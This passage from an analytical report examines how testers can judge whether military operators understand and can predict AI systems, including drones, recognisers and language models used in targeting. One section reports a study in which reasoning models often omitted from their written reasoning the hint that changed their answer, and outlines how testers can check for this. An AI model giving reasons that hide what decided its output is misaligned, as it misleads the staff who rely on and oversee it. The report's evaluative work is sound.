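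Stassis reports that Kendall has also suggested using intensive simulation to show whether operators' interventions are necessary, which is closer to a test of appropriate reliance. Suppose an operator overrides a drone 40 times, and testers rerun each case from the same moment without the override. If 30 of the reruns end safely, she may be intervening too readily, although some of those cases may have looked dangerous to any operator. Testers would also have to look for runs in which she should have intervened but didn't, because an operator who never intervened would get a perfect score on a test that counted only unnecessary interventions.

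## Do explanations help operators predict what a system will do?

An operator may override a good drone plan because her screen doesn't show why the software chose it. Designers try to prevent this by building explanations into the system. Some systems explain one output at a time, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led image-recognition software to label it "military truck". Others have a transparency display, which stays on throughout the mission and shows the system's goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty.

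A display of the planner's next move and a highlighted image can both help an operator without improving her mental model. If the display shows that the planner will turn west at the next junction, she can predict the turn by reading it, but that doesn't show that she could have predicted it before the planner computed it. The highlights appear only after the recogniser has labelled the image, so they can improve her predictions only if she learns something from them that applies to the next image.

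### Three levels of transparency

The best-known design for a transparency display comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the question of what a display should show about an AI agent. Suppose an operator supervises several drones and asks a planner to have one of them inspect a boat in a harbour:

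| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, status and proposed action | Drone 3 will fly to the north pier and arrive in nine minutes |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Drone 1 is closer but has no infrared camera |
| 3 | Expected result and uncertainty | Drone 3 will probably arrive before the boat leaves, but the weather report is four hours old |

With only level 1, the operator might replace Drone 3 with Drone 1 because Drone 1 is closer. Level 2 gives her a reason not to. Chen and colleagues describe icons that show this at a glance. A drone's icon is larger if the drone can arrive sooner and more solid if its equipment suits the task, so Drone 1's icon would be large but faint.

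An operator doesn't always need all three levels. In a hurry, she may be able to decide from the proposed action and its expected result alone. A more transparent display also should not always raise her trust, because a good display makes it clearer when the planner is unreliable.

Level 3 is the hardest to design, because people often misread probabilities. For example, a rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100, but it looks small. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges and pictures instead of single numbers. They cite an air traffic control experiment in which symbols showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than the automation's probability estimate did, even when the screen also showed the logic behind the estimate.

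They also recommend presenting results to military users as chances of success, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. That may help users choose better between two plans. But someone learning where a system breaks down needs to see its failures, so training may need to present results as chances of failure.

### Do transparency displays improve decisions?

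*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested three levels of agent transparency with participants acting as the operator of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an AI agent recommended a best plan and a second-best one. Each participant did eight missions at each level. In three of those eight, the agent's best plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

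Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. This was encouraging for designers because earlier studies had found that better performance came with more work and slower responses.

Someone who always accepted the agent's first plan would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. To do better, participants had to notice when the plan conflicted with something they knew but the agent had not taken into account. Displaying the agent's reasoning should help, because it shows which facts the plan depends on. The experiment is therefore good evidence that transparency can improve decisions about when to accept a plan, but weaker evidence about prediction, because participants judged plans already on the screen.

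Adding uncertainty to the display has had mixed effects. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that it did not raise operators' trust any further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface based on the same three levels, found that adding uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, although operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the display. A programme that chose the display crews found easiest to use might have rejected the one that helped them most.

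### Predicting a game-playing agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested prediction directly. They built a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank had to attack one of four quadrants at each turn. The agent had learned by trial and error to estimate the future score from each possible attack. It made a separate estimate for each type of reward or penalty, added them up and chose the attack with the highest total:

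Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game, a is a possible attack and c is a type of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or hitting a friendly one. For example, the agent might predict +120 points from damaging a large fort and −30 from harm to its own side, a total of 90. If it predicted +80 and −5 for a small fort, a total of 75, it would attack the large fort.

The researchers assigned 124 students who had never taken an AI course to four groups. One group saw bars showing these separate estimates. Another saw saliency maps, which brighten the objects that most affect the estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's attack, then saw what the agent did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent worked, which the researchers scored.

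Students who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Neither explanation alone gave a significant improvement over no explanation, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The bars also showed that the agent's estimates often included heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when the target was an enemy. Only eight of the 124 students pointed out this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars.

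The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group, and no group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a later review of this work, reports that the bars helped prediction more than the saliency maps did, but that no explanation was clearly best. So a student could learn to describe the agent better without learning to predict it reliably. Knowing that the planner "maximises its long-term score" doesn't help an operator much if she can't work out which route scores highest.

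The researchers suspected that people couldn't form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of the game. They built another agent that looked ahead by predicting how a game would unfold, and showed users its tree of possible moves. Eleven students who saw the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation. Eleven others, who saw an agent that didn't look ahead, made 20. More comments don't necessarily mean better predictions, but the result suggests that the choice of system limits how much any display can explain.

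More recent work shows how one explanation can both help and mislead. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues re-examined predictions that 69 people had made about an AI playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. About half had a new interface panel listing the five moves the AI had rated highest on its previous turn. The two groups differed noticeably on six of 17 predictions. In three, the game was still on the same course, so the old list was a good guide to the next move. In the other three, the game had just changed direction, and people with the panel were significantly more likely to pick an outdated move from the list.

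More than a third of the people who had the panel praised it. The new interface also included other changes, so the panel may not account for the whole difference. But a convoy's route planner could cause the same problem if it listed its five best routes and left the list on the screen after the enemy destroyed a bridge. Designers could clear the list whenever the situation changed, and testers should include changing situations among the cases that operators predict.

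### Which explanations help?

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation and found clear evidence of benefit in very few cases. A method called LIME helped people predict the outputs of a model that classified rows in a table. LIME approximates the model's behaviour near a particular case with a simple formula and shows which inputs mattered most. Another method, which showed a similar example from the training data, helped people predict how a change to the input would affect the output.

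Five methods, two types of data (text and tables) and two types of prediction task give 20 possible comparisons. If none of the methods worked, about one comparison would still pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. The two successes are therefore good candidates for further testing, but a programme shouldn't install either method because of this experiment alone. Users' ratings did not predict which explanations would help them, which is another reason not to choose a display by asking crews what they like.

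In a study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, online workers learned to predict an AI from feedback. The researchers also tested several explanations, but these did not make the AI more predictable.

Some models need no separate explanation, because people can see their internal workings. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a model. They varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see its formula. Participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they could see the formula and it had few features. But seeing the formula did not help them catch the model's large errors. If anything, it made them worse at this, perhaps because the numbers distracted them from noticing that the flat was unusual.

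This seems to conflict with the drone-planning experiment, in which more information about the agent helped people reject bad plans. The results may differ because the planner's errors came from facts that participants already had and could compare with its reasoning. A formula for the price of a flat shows how the model weighs each feature, but the user still has to notice when the weights don't suit a particular flat. If that is the reason, an explanation will help most when it states something the operator can check, such as the age of a weather report.

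### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Eleven teams developed explanation methods, and another studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, and 10,800 of them worked through a study on their own, mostly online.

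As the programme ended, Turek, who managed it in its last two years, summarised the findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Measurements could change over time, so a result from a crew's first hour with a display may not hold after a month.

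The programme produced no single method that suited every user, which is unsurprising because a developer looking for a fault has time to study details that would distract a pilot. Some explanation techniques helped developers improve the AI itself. One raised a classifier's accuracy on aircraft images from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent by checking whether the classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in training.

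In a study with radiologists, the explanations were examples of scans that the AI had learned from. The radiologists predicted the AI's diagnosis of a collapsed lung better than they predicted whether the patient actually had one. This shows that they were not just making their own diagnosis and assuming that the AI would agree. But the study didn't compare radiologists who saw the examples with others who didn't, so it can't show how much the examples contributed to the predictions.

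### When the stated reason is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the output. An operator can find an unfaithful explanation reasonable and learn a false rule from it.

Suppose a route planner avoids tracks with poor radio reception, but the explanation on its screen is that it avoids mud. On 80 of 100 training routes, the two rules lead to the same choice because the muddy tracks are mostly in valleys where reception is poor. An operator who believes the explanation predicts 80 routes correctly and concludes that she understands the planner. Then the unit moves to a dry area with deep valleys, where the rules lead to the same choice on only 30 routes in 100. Her accuracy falls to 30 per cent, and she has no reason to expect the drop. An operator with no explanation might also predict badly there, but she would be less likely to feel sure of her predictions.

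Testers can check for this by changing the stated cause and running the system again. If the planner still avoids the track after they remove the mud from its map, mud was not necessary for that decision. They should also add mud to a track with good reception, because a planner that avoids tracks for either mud or poor reception would pass only one of these checks. Software made the saliency maps in the strategy game in a similar way, by removing a tank or turning a friendly object into an enemy and measuring how the estimates changed. Faithful explanations prevent one kind of harm, but they don't guarantee that people can use them. Anderson and colleagues did not simplify their explanations, and the students' predictions were still inconsistent.

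Language models make the problem more serious because they can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. If a model switched to that option when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

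The hints were artificial and developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But a military tester can use the same method on any model that recommends courses of action. Suppose a model recommends the northern route and cites terrain and fuel. The tester then adds a line to the briefing saying that the commander prefers the south. If the model now recommends the south and still cites only terrain and fuel, the reasons it gives the staff omit the commander's preference, which was decisive.

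Even a faithful explanation can contain too much information. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that uses panels, colours and positions to show five kinds of information about risk and trust. They warn that users would have to remember too many combinations, and that icons with quite different meanings could look almost the same. Working out what such an icon means also takes the operator's attention away from the video.

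A fluent explanation may also lead people to accept an output without checking it. Suppose a recogniser is right 90 per cent of the time and gives a one-sentence explanation with each label. With the explanation, operators accept 85 per cent of correct labels instead of 80, and 55 per cent of wrong labels instead of 40. In every 100 labels, they accept 4.5 more correct ones and 1.5 more wrong ones. The explanation does more harm than good if accepting a wrong label is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which is likely for a weapon and less likely for a supply inventory.

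### Can people check the rules instead?

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by writing rules in formal logic for what an autonomous system must and must not do. If software enforces these rules, they accurately describe the system's limits, but people may not be able to understand them.

One common language for this is signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how quantities may change over time. A rule for a supply vehicle might be:

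G[0,20] (distance to minefield > 50) ∧ F[0,20] (at depot)

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", so for the next 20 minutes the vehicle must stay more than 50 metres from the minefield, and at some point it must be at the depot. This rule is wrong if the crew need the vehicle to be at the depot at the end, even though it looks adequate. The vehicle could satisfy it by reaching the depot after five minutes and driving away again.

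*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether people notice such gaps. Its 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether sets of STL rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Their average accuracy was 45 per cent (standard deviation 20; 95 per cent confidence interval about 40 to 50), which is no better than guessing yes or no at random.

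Familiarity with formal methods, level of education, and the validity of the rules all affected accuracy. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting the rules better and training people to check them, and they want researchers to test these improvements before calling formal rules interpretable. Formal rules can still be used to constrain a system, since software can check whether a vehicle obeys them, but the result suggests that a commander who is given the formulas won't necessarily know what the vehicle might do.

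### Simpler systems, narrower use or more practice

If operators can't predict what a system will do, the programme can change the system instead of explaining it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work out by hand what models would do with a given input, and then with a slightly different one. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations in the model rose. A rule with three yes-or-no checks takes three operations, while a weighted sum of ten inputs takes 19 (ten multiplications and nine additions), although both are simple by the standards of modern AI.

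This remedy has limits because no one can work through an image recogniser by hand, but engineers can still simplify the behaviour that an operator has to predict. In the school-bus case, they could make the classifier display "unknown" whenever its highest score was below 0.8. The blurred object, which scored 0.36, would then appear as "unknown", as the operator already expected, so part of her false belief would become true without any explanation or training. However, people would have to check more images by eye, and the classifier could still give a bus a high score for the wrong label.

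A unit can also narrow the conditions in which it uses the system. A pilot who is ordered not to use a threat recogniser over forest doesn't need to predict how it behaves there. The more the unit flies over forest, the more use of the system it loses. The restriction also works only if the crew can tell when it applies, which is easy for forest but hard if it depends on a property of the image that nobody can see.

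Practice with feedback is perhaps the alternative to explanations with the best evidence. It improved predictions in the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, while explanations did not. It also takes up time before the mission instead of during it. But people learn only about the kinds of case they practise on, so an operator who never saw a bus in training may still be surprised by how the system handles one. The strongest argument for explanations is that they could in principle warn her about cases she has never seen.

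The two can also work together. In the after-action review experiment, a structured procedure helped people find more faults in the same diagrams of the AI's reasoning. Explanations may therefore be more useful in debriefs, when crews have time to question them, than during a fight.

### What testers should compare

To find out whether an explanation helps, testers should randomly assign crews to three groups: one with the explanation, one without it, and one without it that gets extra practice with feedback. The extra practice should last as long as the first group spends learning to read the explanation. Otherwise the first group might do better only because it spent longer with the system.

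Each crew should make predictions about new cases and then carry out a mission. For the predictions, testers should hide the explanation of the case in question, so that they measure what crews have learned and not what they can read off the screen. The mission should have the display as it would be in the field. It should include some bad recommendations, because an explanation that makes crews accept everything will look harmless if the system is always right. The two results may differ:

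| Predictions | Mission results | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Crews learn from the explanation and use what they learn | Keep it |
| Better | No better | Crews are too busy to use it, or already did well enough | Move it to training |
| No better | Better | Crews use it to check individual outputs | Keep it, and plan for its failure |
| No better | Worse | It distracts or misleads crews | Remove or redesign it |

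If a crew performs better with the display but doesn't predict the system's behavior any better, the crew is relying on the display, so testers should also check what happens when the display goes blank or shows old information.

If crews' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, testers need about 36 crews per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point improvement. About 20 crews in total would be enough if each worked both with and without the explanation, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a crew's two scores. But crews that start with the explanation may remember what it taught them and do better without it than they otherwise would, which would hide part of the benefit. A programme with only 12 crews could still find out which explanations confuse people, and leave a larger trial to test whether the explanation improves performance.

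## Do results carry over to other crews, later versions and language models?

A test of understanding measures how well particular people understand one version of a system when they use it for certain tasks. By the time a commander reads the result, a different crew may be using a newer version. Armed forces are also adopting language models, whose users can change the task with each request.

### Whose understanding did the test measure?

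The people who are easiest to recruit for a test often don't represent ordinary crews. The developer's engineers have watched the system fail hundreds of times, and some of what they know never reached the manual. They may also avoid failures without noticing, for example by waiting for the camera to settle before they ask for a label. Contractors' own operators have much the same advantage, as does a "golden crew", a hand-picked team of the best operators in the force.

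Suppose a golden crew foresees 85 per cent of a recogniser's failures and ordinary crews foresee 55 per cent. If one crew in 20 is as good as the golden crew, the average for the force is 56.5 per cent, so a test that used only the golden crew would overstate the average by almost 30 points. A golden crew, like the system's engineers, is still useful in a trial run to find out whether anybody can foresee the failures.

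A representative group matches the force in experience, training and how recently its members used the system. With 24 places, testers might recruit eight operators straight from training, eight with a year's experience and eight veterans. Suppose these groups make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the force, and predict 50, 70 and 60 per cent of failures respectively. Weighted by each group's share of the force, the average is 57 per cent. Testers should also report the three results separately, because each group may need different training.

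Veterans could do worse than people with a year's experience if they learned on an older system. The lee helmsman on the USS *John S. McCain* was a qualified sailor, but he came from a ship with a different console. Veterans do have the advantage of knowing the job. An analyst who can identify vehicles herself will catch many wrong labels even if she knows little about the recogniser. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft identification experiment, people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew least. Testers therefore can't treat beginners' results as the worst case.

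### What months of use do to a mental model

Daily use gives an operator plenty of feedback on ordinary cases and very little on rare ones, but her confidence may grow in both. Suppose that after training she is 80 per cent sure of her predictions on average and gets 75 per cent right. A year later she is 95 per cent sure and gets 78 per cent right. Her accuracy has improved slightly, but her overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 17. By then she may also explain away failures that contradict what she believes, so a mistaken belief that could have been corrected quickly in the first week may take much longer to correct.

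Operators forget what they rarely use, which often includes what they would need in an emergency. Some of the Patriot officers' skills had faded this way by 2003. Testers can measure the loss by giving the same operators a short test again, without warning, after three months. If 90 per cent of them knew after training that a ready launcher fires in automatic mode, and 72 per cent still know it three months later, about 58 per cent will know it after six months if the same proportion forget in the second three months. A unit that wants to keep the figure above 70 per cent would need a refresher about every three months.

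Operators can also lose some of their skill at doing the job without the system. The analyst in an earlier example got 94 per cent of vehicles right by using a recogniser only in daylight and her own eyes at dusk. If a year of relying on the recogniser by day lowers her unaided accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, her overall result falls to 89 per cent. A prediction task alone would not detect this drop, because she still understands the recogniser as well as ever.

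### How a more accurate version can hurt the team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so her trust is now misplaced even though the AI is more accurate overall.

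The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers and an AI called Marvin looked for defective objects. Which objects counted as defective was random, so workers couldn't get better at spotting them, but they could learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised this to 85 per cent.

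Teams did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error. Otherwise, they did worse than they would have with no update, because workers had to learn a new pattern of failures.

The payoffs show how this can happen. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts 80 of every 100 recommendations and earns $3.20. In an extreme case, all 15 of the new Marvin's errors fall where the old one was right. If she keeps to her old rule, 65 of the 80 recommendations she accepts are right and 15 are wrong, so she earns only $0.20 (65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16). A newcomer who accepted every recommendation would earn $1.00.

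Workers in the game found out after each object whether they had been right. Military crews often don't get this feedback, so they may take longer to notice that the system now makes errors in different cases than before.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the extreme case above, C is 65/80, or 81 per cent, even though the update wipes out nearly all of the worker's earnings. The researchers also trained two kinds of model on real data about crime, credit and hospital deaths, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The larger training set improved performance every time, but compatibility ranged from only 40 to 76 per cent. A model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point, so updates to a mature military system may score higher.

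Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what they train the model to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding new errors. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring updates to each user. Tailoring seems less suitable for crews who share equipment, because a version tailored to one operator could surprise the next.

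### When the training describes an old version

The CDAO's guidance gives the case of a threat-warning system whose training still describes an old version. With invented numbers, the two versions might compare like this:

| Terrain | Threats | Old version detects | New version detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 500 | 480 | 485 |
| Forest | 300 | 180 | 282 |
| Desert | 200 | 190 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 907 (91%) |

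Crews are trained to search by eye over forest, which lets them find 80 per cent of the threats that the system misses there. With the old version, crew and system together find 946 threats. With the new version and the old training, they find about 921, because crews still search over forest while the system misses 60 threats over desert. If crews were trained to search over desert instead, they would find 955.

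Crews wouldn't learn where to look from a release note that accurately reported a rise in detection from 85 to 91 per cent.

### What should trigger a retest?

Testing every crew after every update would be too expensive. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* recommends "periodic or event-driven revalidation" of a system after fielding, and makes any declaration of assurance conditional on this continuing work. The same approach would suit tests of operators.

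A change in the pattern of errors is one good reason to retest a crew. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and list those that only the old version got right. If most of these share a feature that a crew can see, such as desert terrain, a short briefing and a prediction test on 20 such cases may be enough. If they share no obvious feature, operators may need to check the system's output more often until someone finds the pattern. A new display or a different default mode is also a reason to retest, even if the model's outputs are identical.

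A new mission can call for a retest even if the system hasn't been updated. Suppose a crew has learned to predict how a minesweeper behaves in open water, and the Navy then sends it into a harbour full of anchor chains. The vehicle is the same, but the old test didn't measure how well the crew can predict its behaviour around chains.

Drift is harder to notice. Its causes include changes in input data, worn sensors and material fatigue, according to the framework, and some systems also keep learning after they enter service. Suppose a recogniser normally gets 5 per cent of labels wrong. A unit that checks 100 random labels a week should find about five errors. If it raises an alarm when it finds 12 or more in a week, it will get a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, the unit will take a little over three weeks on average to raise the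 alarm.

This check would miss the change if the recogniser stopped making errors at dusk and started making as many at noon, because the weekly total would stay at five. The unit needs to record the conditions as well as the number of errors. It also needs a way to find out which labels were right, which may be easy for a truck at a checkpoint but very hard for one behind enemy lines.

### Why language models are harder to learn

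A recogniser does one job, so testers can list many of the conditions that matter, but users can ask a language model almost anything and get some answer. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that about 1.5 million people in the department were using AI, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, adds that GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to language models and AI agents, reached more than 1.3 million users within months. A test group of 24 could not represent all these people and everything they ask.

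A model's success at one task is also weak evidence that it will succeed at another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found large differences in performance even between tasks based on the same dataset. A model that reliably extracts a unit's name and location from a report may therefore be poor at estimating the unit's strength from the same report.

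The wording of a request matters because a language model bases each short piece of text it writes on all the text so far, including the request. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and software selects one, often with some randomness. Suppose a planner asks for "the quickest safe route" and the model gives "north" a probability of 0.52 and "south" 0.48. Asking for "the safest quick route" might change these to 0.46 and 0.54. Once the model has written "south", the rest of its answer depends partly on that word, so it may go on to make a convincing case for the southern route.

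People find the effects of some wording changes much harder to predict than others. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered follow-up questions. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the change was one of degree, but only 36 per cent when it reversed an assumption built into the question. That is worse than chance for a yes-or-no prediction, so they probably had a mistaken idea of how the model would respond. Seeing the model's explanations raised overall accuracy only from 61 to 63 per cent, but average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

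### What people infer from a model's successes

People often wrongly infer what a language model can do from its answers to other questions. Similar inferences about a person are reasonable, such as expecting someone who answers a hard physics question correctly to be able to do basic arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

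For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a language model's answer to one didn't change how people expected it to do on the other. When people did change their minds, they were sometimes wrong to. Those who saw a language model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a simple sum, which it then got wrong. The researchers' statistical model also predicts that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one. Two operators may therefore form different views of the same language model just because one of them saw it fail in the first week.

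A more capable model can do worse in practice if it leads people to ask questions it gets wrong. One model might be able to do arithmetic but no other mathematics. Its users soon learn this, ask it only for arithmetic and always get the right answer. A better model can also do advanced calculus, but fails at elementary calculus. Its users reasonably conclude that it can do all three, ask for each equally often, and get a wrong answer a third of the time.

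Vafa and colleagues compared eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest for a user who would rely on a model that seemed more than 50 per cent likely to be right, but lowest for a user who required 99 per cent. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But at the 99 per cent threshold all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, so the ranking matters less than how poorly all the models did. The measure also averages people's expectations rather than counting the questions on which a cautious user would have relied on the model.

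### Fluent answers and hidden doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Participants couldn't see those probabilities.

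In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

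The gap narrowed when the researchers used only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. But participants' own answers did not become more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know enough to correct the model. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps an operator only if she can check the answer.

People find omissions particularly hard to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured how often participants missed an error in a model's reasoning and still reported high trust in the model or reliance on it. The rate for omissions was 42 per cent when the model's verdict was correct and 35 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for contradictions and invented content. A summary of a proposed target could, for example, omit a school next door.

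Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Later models may be better at expressing doubt. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 0.48 for other models. But a high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence. A model whose stated confidence is 95 per cent when it is right 75 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent when it is right 65 per cent of the time, is 20 points too confident in both cases.

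*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. In one condition, 123 answers in this range had an average confidence of 98.5, but only 83 per cent were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more distinct levels of confidence. Operators who learn what "95 per cent sure" means from one company's model therefore shouldn't assume that it means the same from another's.

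### Can operators learn where a language model fails?

Training can help if a model's failures follow patterns that people can remember. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it.

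The researchers looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong on at least one attempt in three. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, covering 37.6 per cent of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2 per cent. A user who learned GPT-4o's one pattern would still be unprepared for almost 89 per cent of its errors. If this also happens with newer models, better versions will fail less often, but instructors will have fewer error patterns to teach.

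An earlier attempt to teach users such patterns had not improved their accuracy when a language model helped them answer questions. Stringham and colleagues asked users to predict whether the model would be right, and found that teaching improved these predictions. Both results make sense if people learned when to distrust the model but couldn't solve the problems themselves. Military testers should therefore measure both how well operators predict whether the system will be right and how well they perform the task with its help. An operator who correctly distrusts a target recommendation may need the original imagery or a second analyst more than another lesson.

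### Language models in US targeting

The most detailed account here of language models in US targeting is a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and foreign policy. It says that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every 86 seconds. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 50 people shared that work equally, each would have three minutes per decision.

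These figures measure speed, not how often staff rejected a recommendation, whether they rejected the right ones, or whether they could tell which were weak. Three minutes may be enough to check a coordinate against a report, but probably not to discover what the report's summary left out.

The commentary also reports that Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly in 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those results predate Epic Fury, and according to the commentary, nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed. The commentary adds that leading language models invent content in roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries on a benchmark called HalluLens. These rates shouldn't be read as error rates for targeting, because a model given intelligence reports to work from may do much better than one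 answering from memory.

According to War on the Rocks, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 reinforced the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for deploying new AI models. It also called for reliable and controllable AI and for standard test methods, but did not name an office responsible for ensuring that systems met these aims. On 1 May the Pentagon had increased the number of companies authorised to supply such models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company releases a new model every four months, the Pentagon will receive one about every 15 days, so testers will still be working on one model when the next arrives.

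The argument for fielding a new model quickly is that it may be easier to use well. If its stated confidence matches its accuracy more closely, waiting six months leaves operators with a tool that is harder to judge. But they won't know whether the new model is better in this way unless someone tests it, and a unit that has learned how one model behaves has to learn the new one from scratch.

The commentary warns that fluent recommendations may make operators defer too much, and that operators may learn to distrust a model if nobody has established where it fails. Both could happen to the same crew, which might accept every recommendation for a month and then stop using the model after one bad error. A single test in the first week would detect the excessive deference but miss the later distrust.

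### If operators can't predict the answers

Prediction is still a reasonable goal for language models, though some people conclude otherwise. Nobody can foresee the exact wording of a long answer, but an operator rarely needs to. She does need to know, for example, that summaries of long reports tend to drop the dates, or that the model gives a coordinate even when the report contains none. Stringham and colleagues' results suggest that people can learn some failures of this kind. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing doesn't yet cover generative AI.

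Where operators can't learn enough, a commander can permit fewer uses. "Summarise intelligence" is too broad a task to permit, because performance varies so much between similar tasks. "List every location in this report and link each one to its sentence" is narrow enough to test, and a user can check each link. A written rule won't keep staff to that task if the screen still has a box that accepts any request, so the software should offer a form for the permitted task instead. But staff then lose the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

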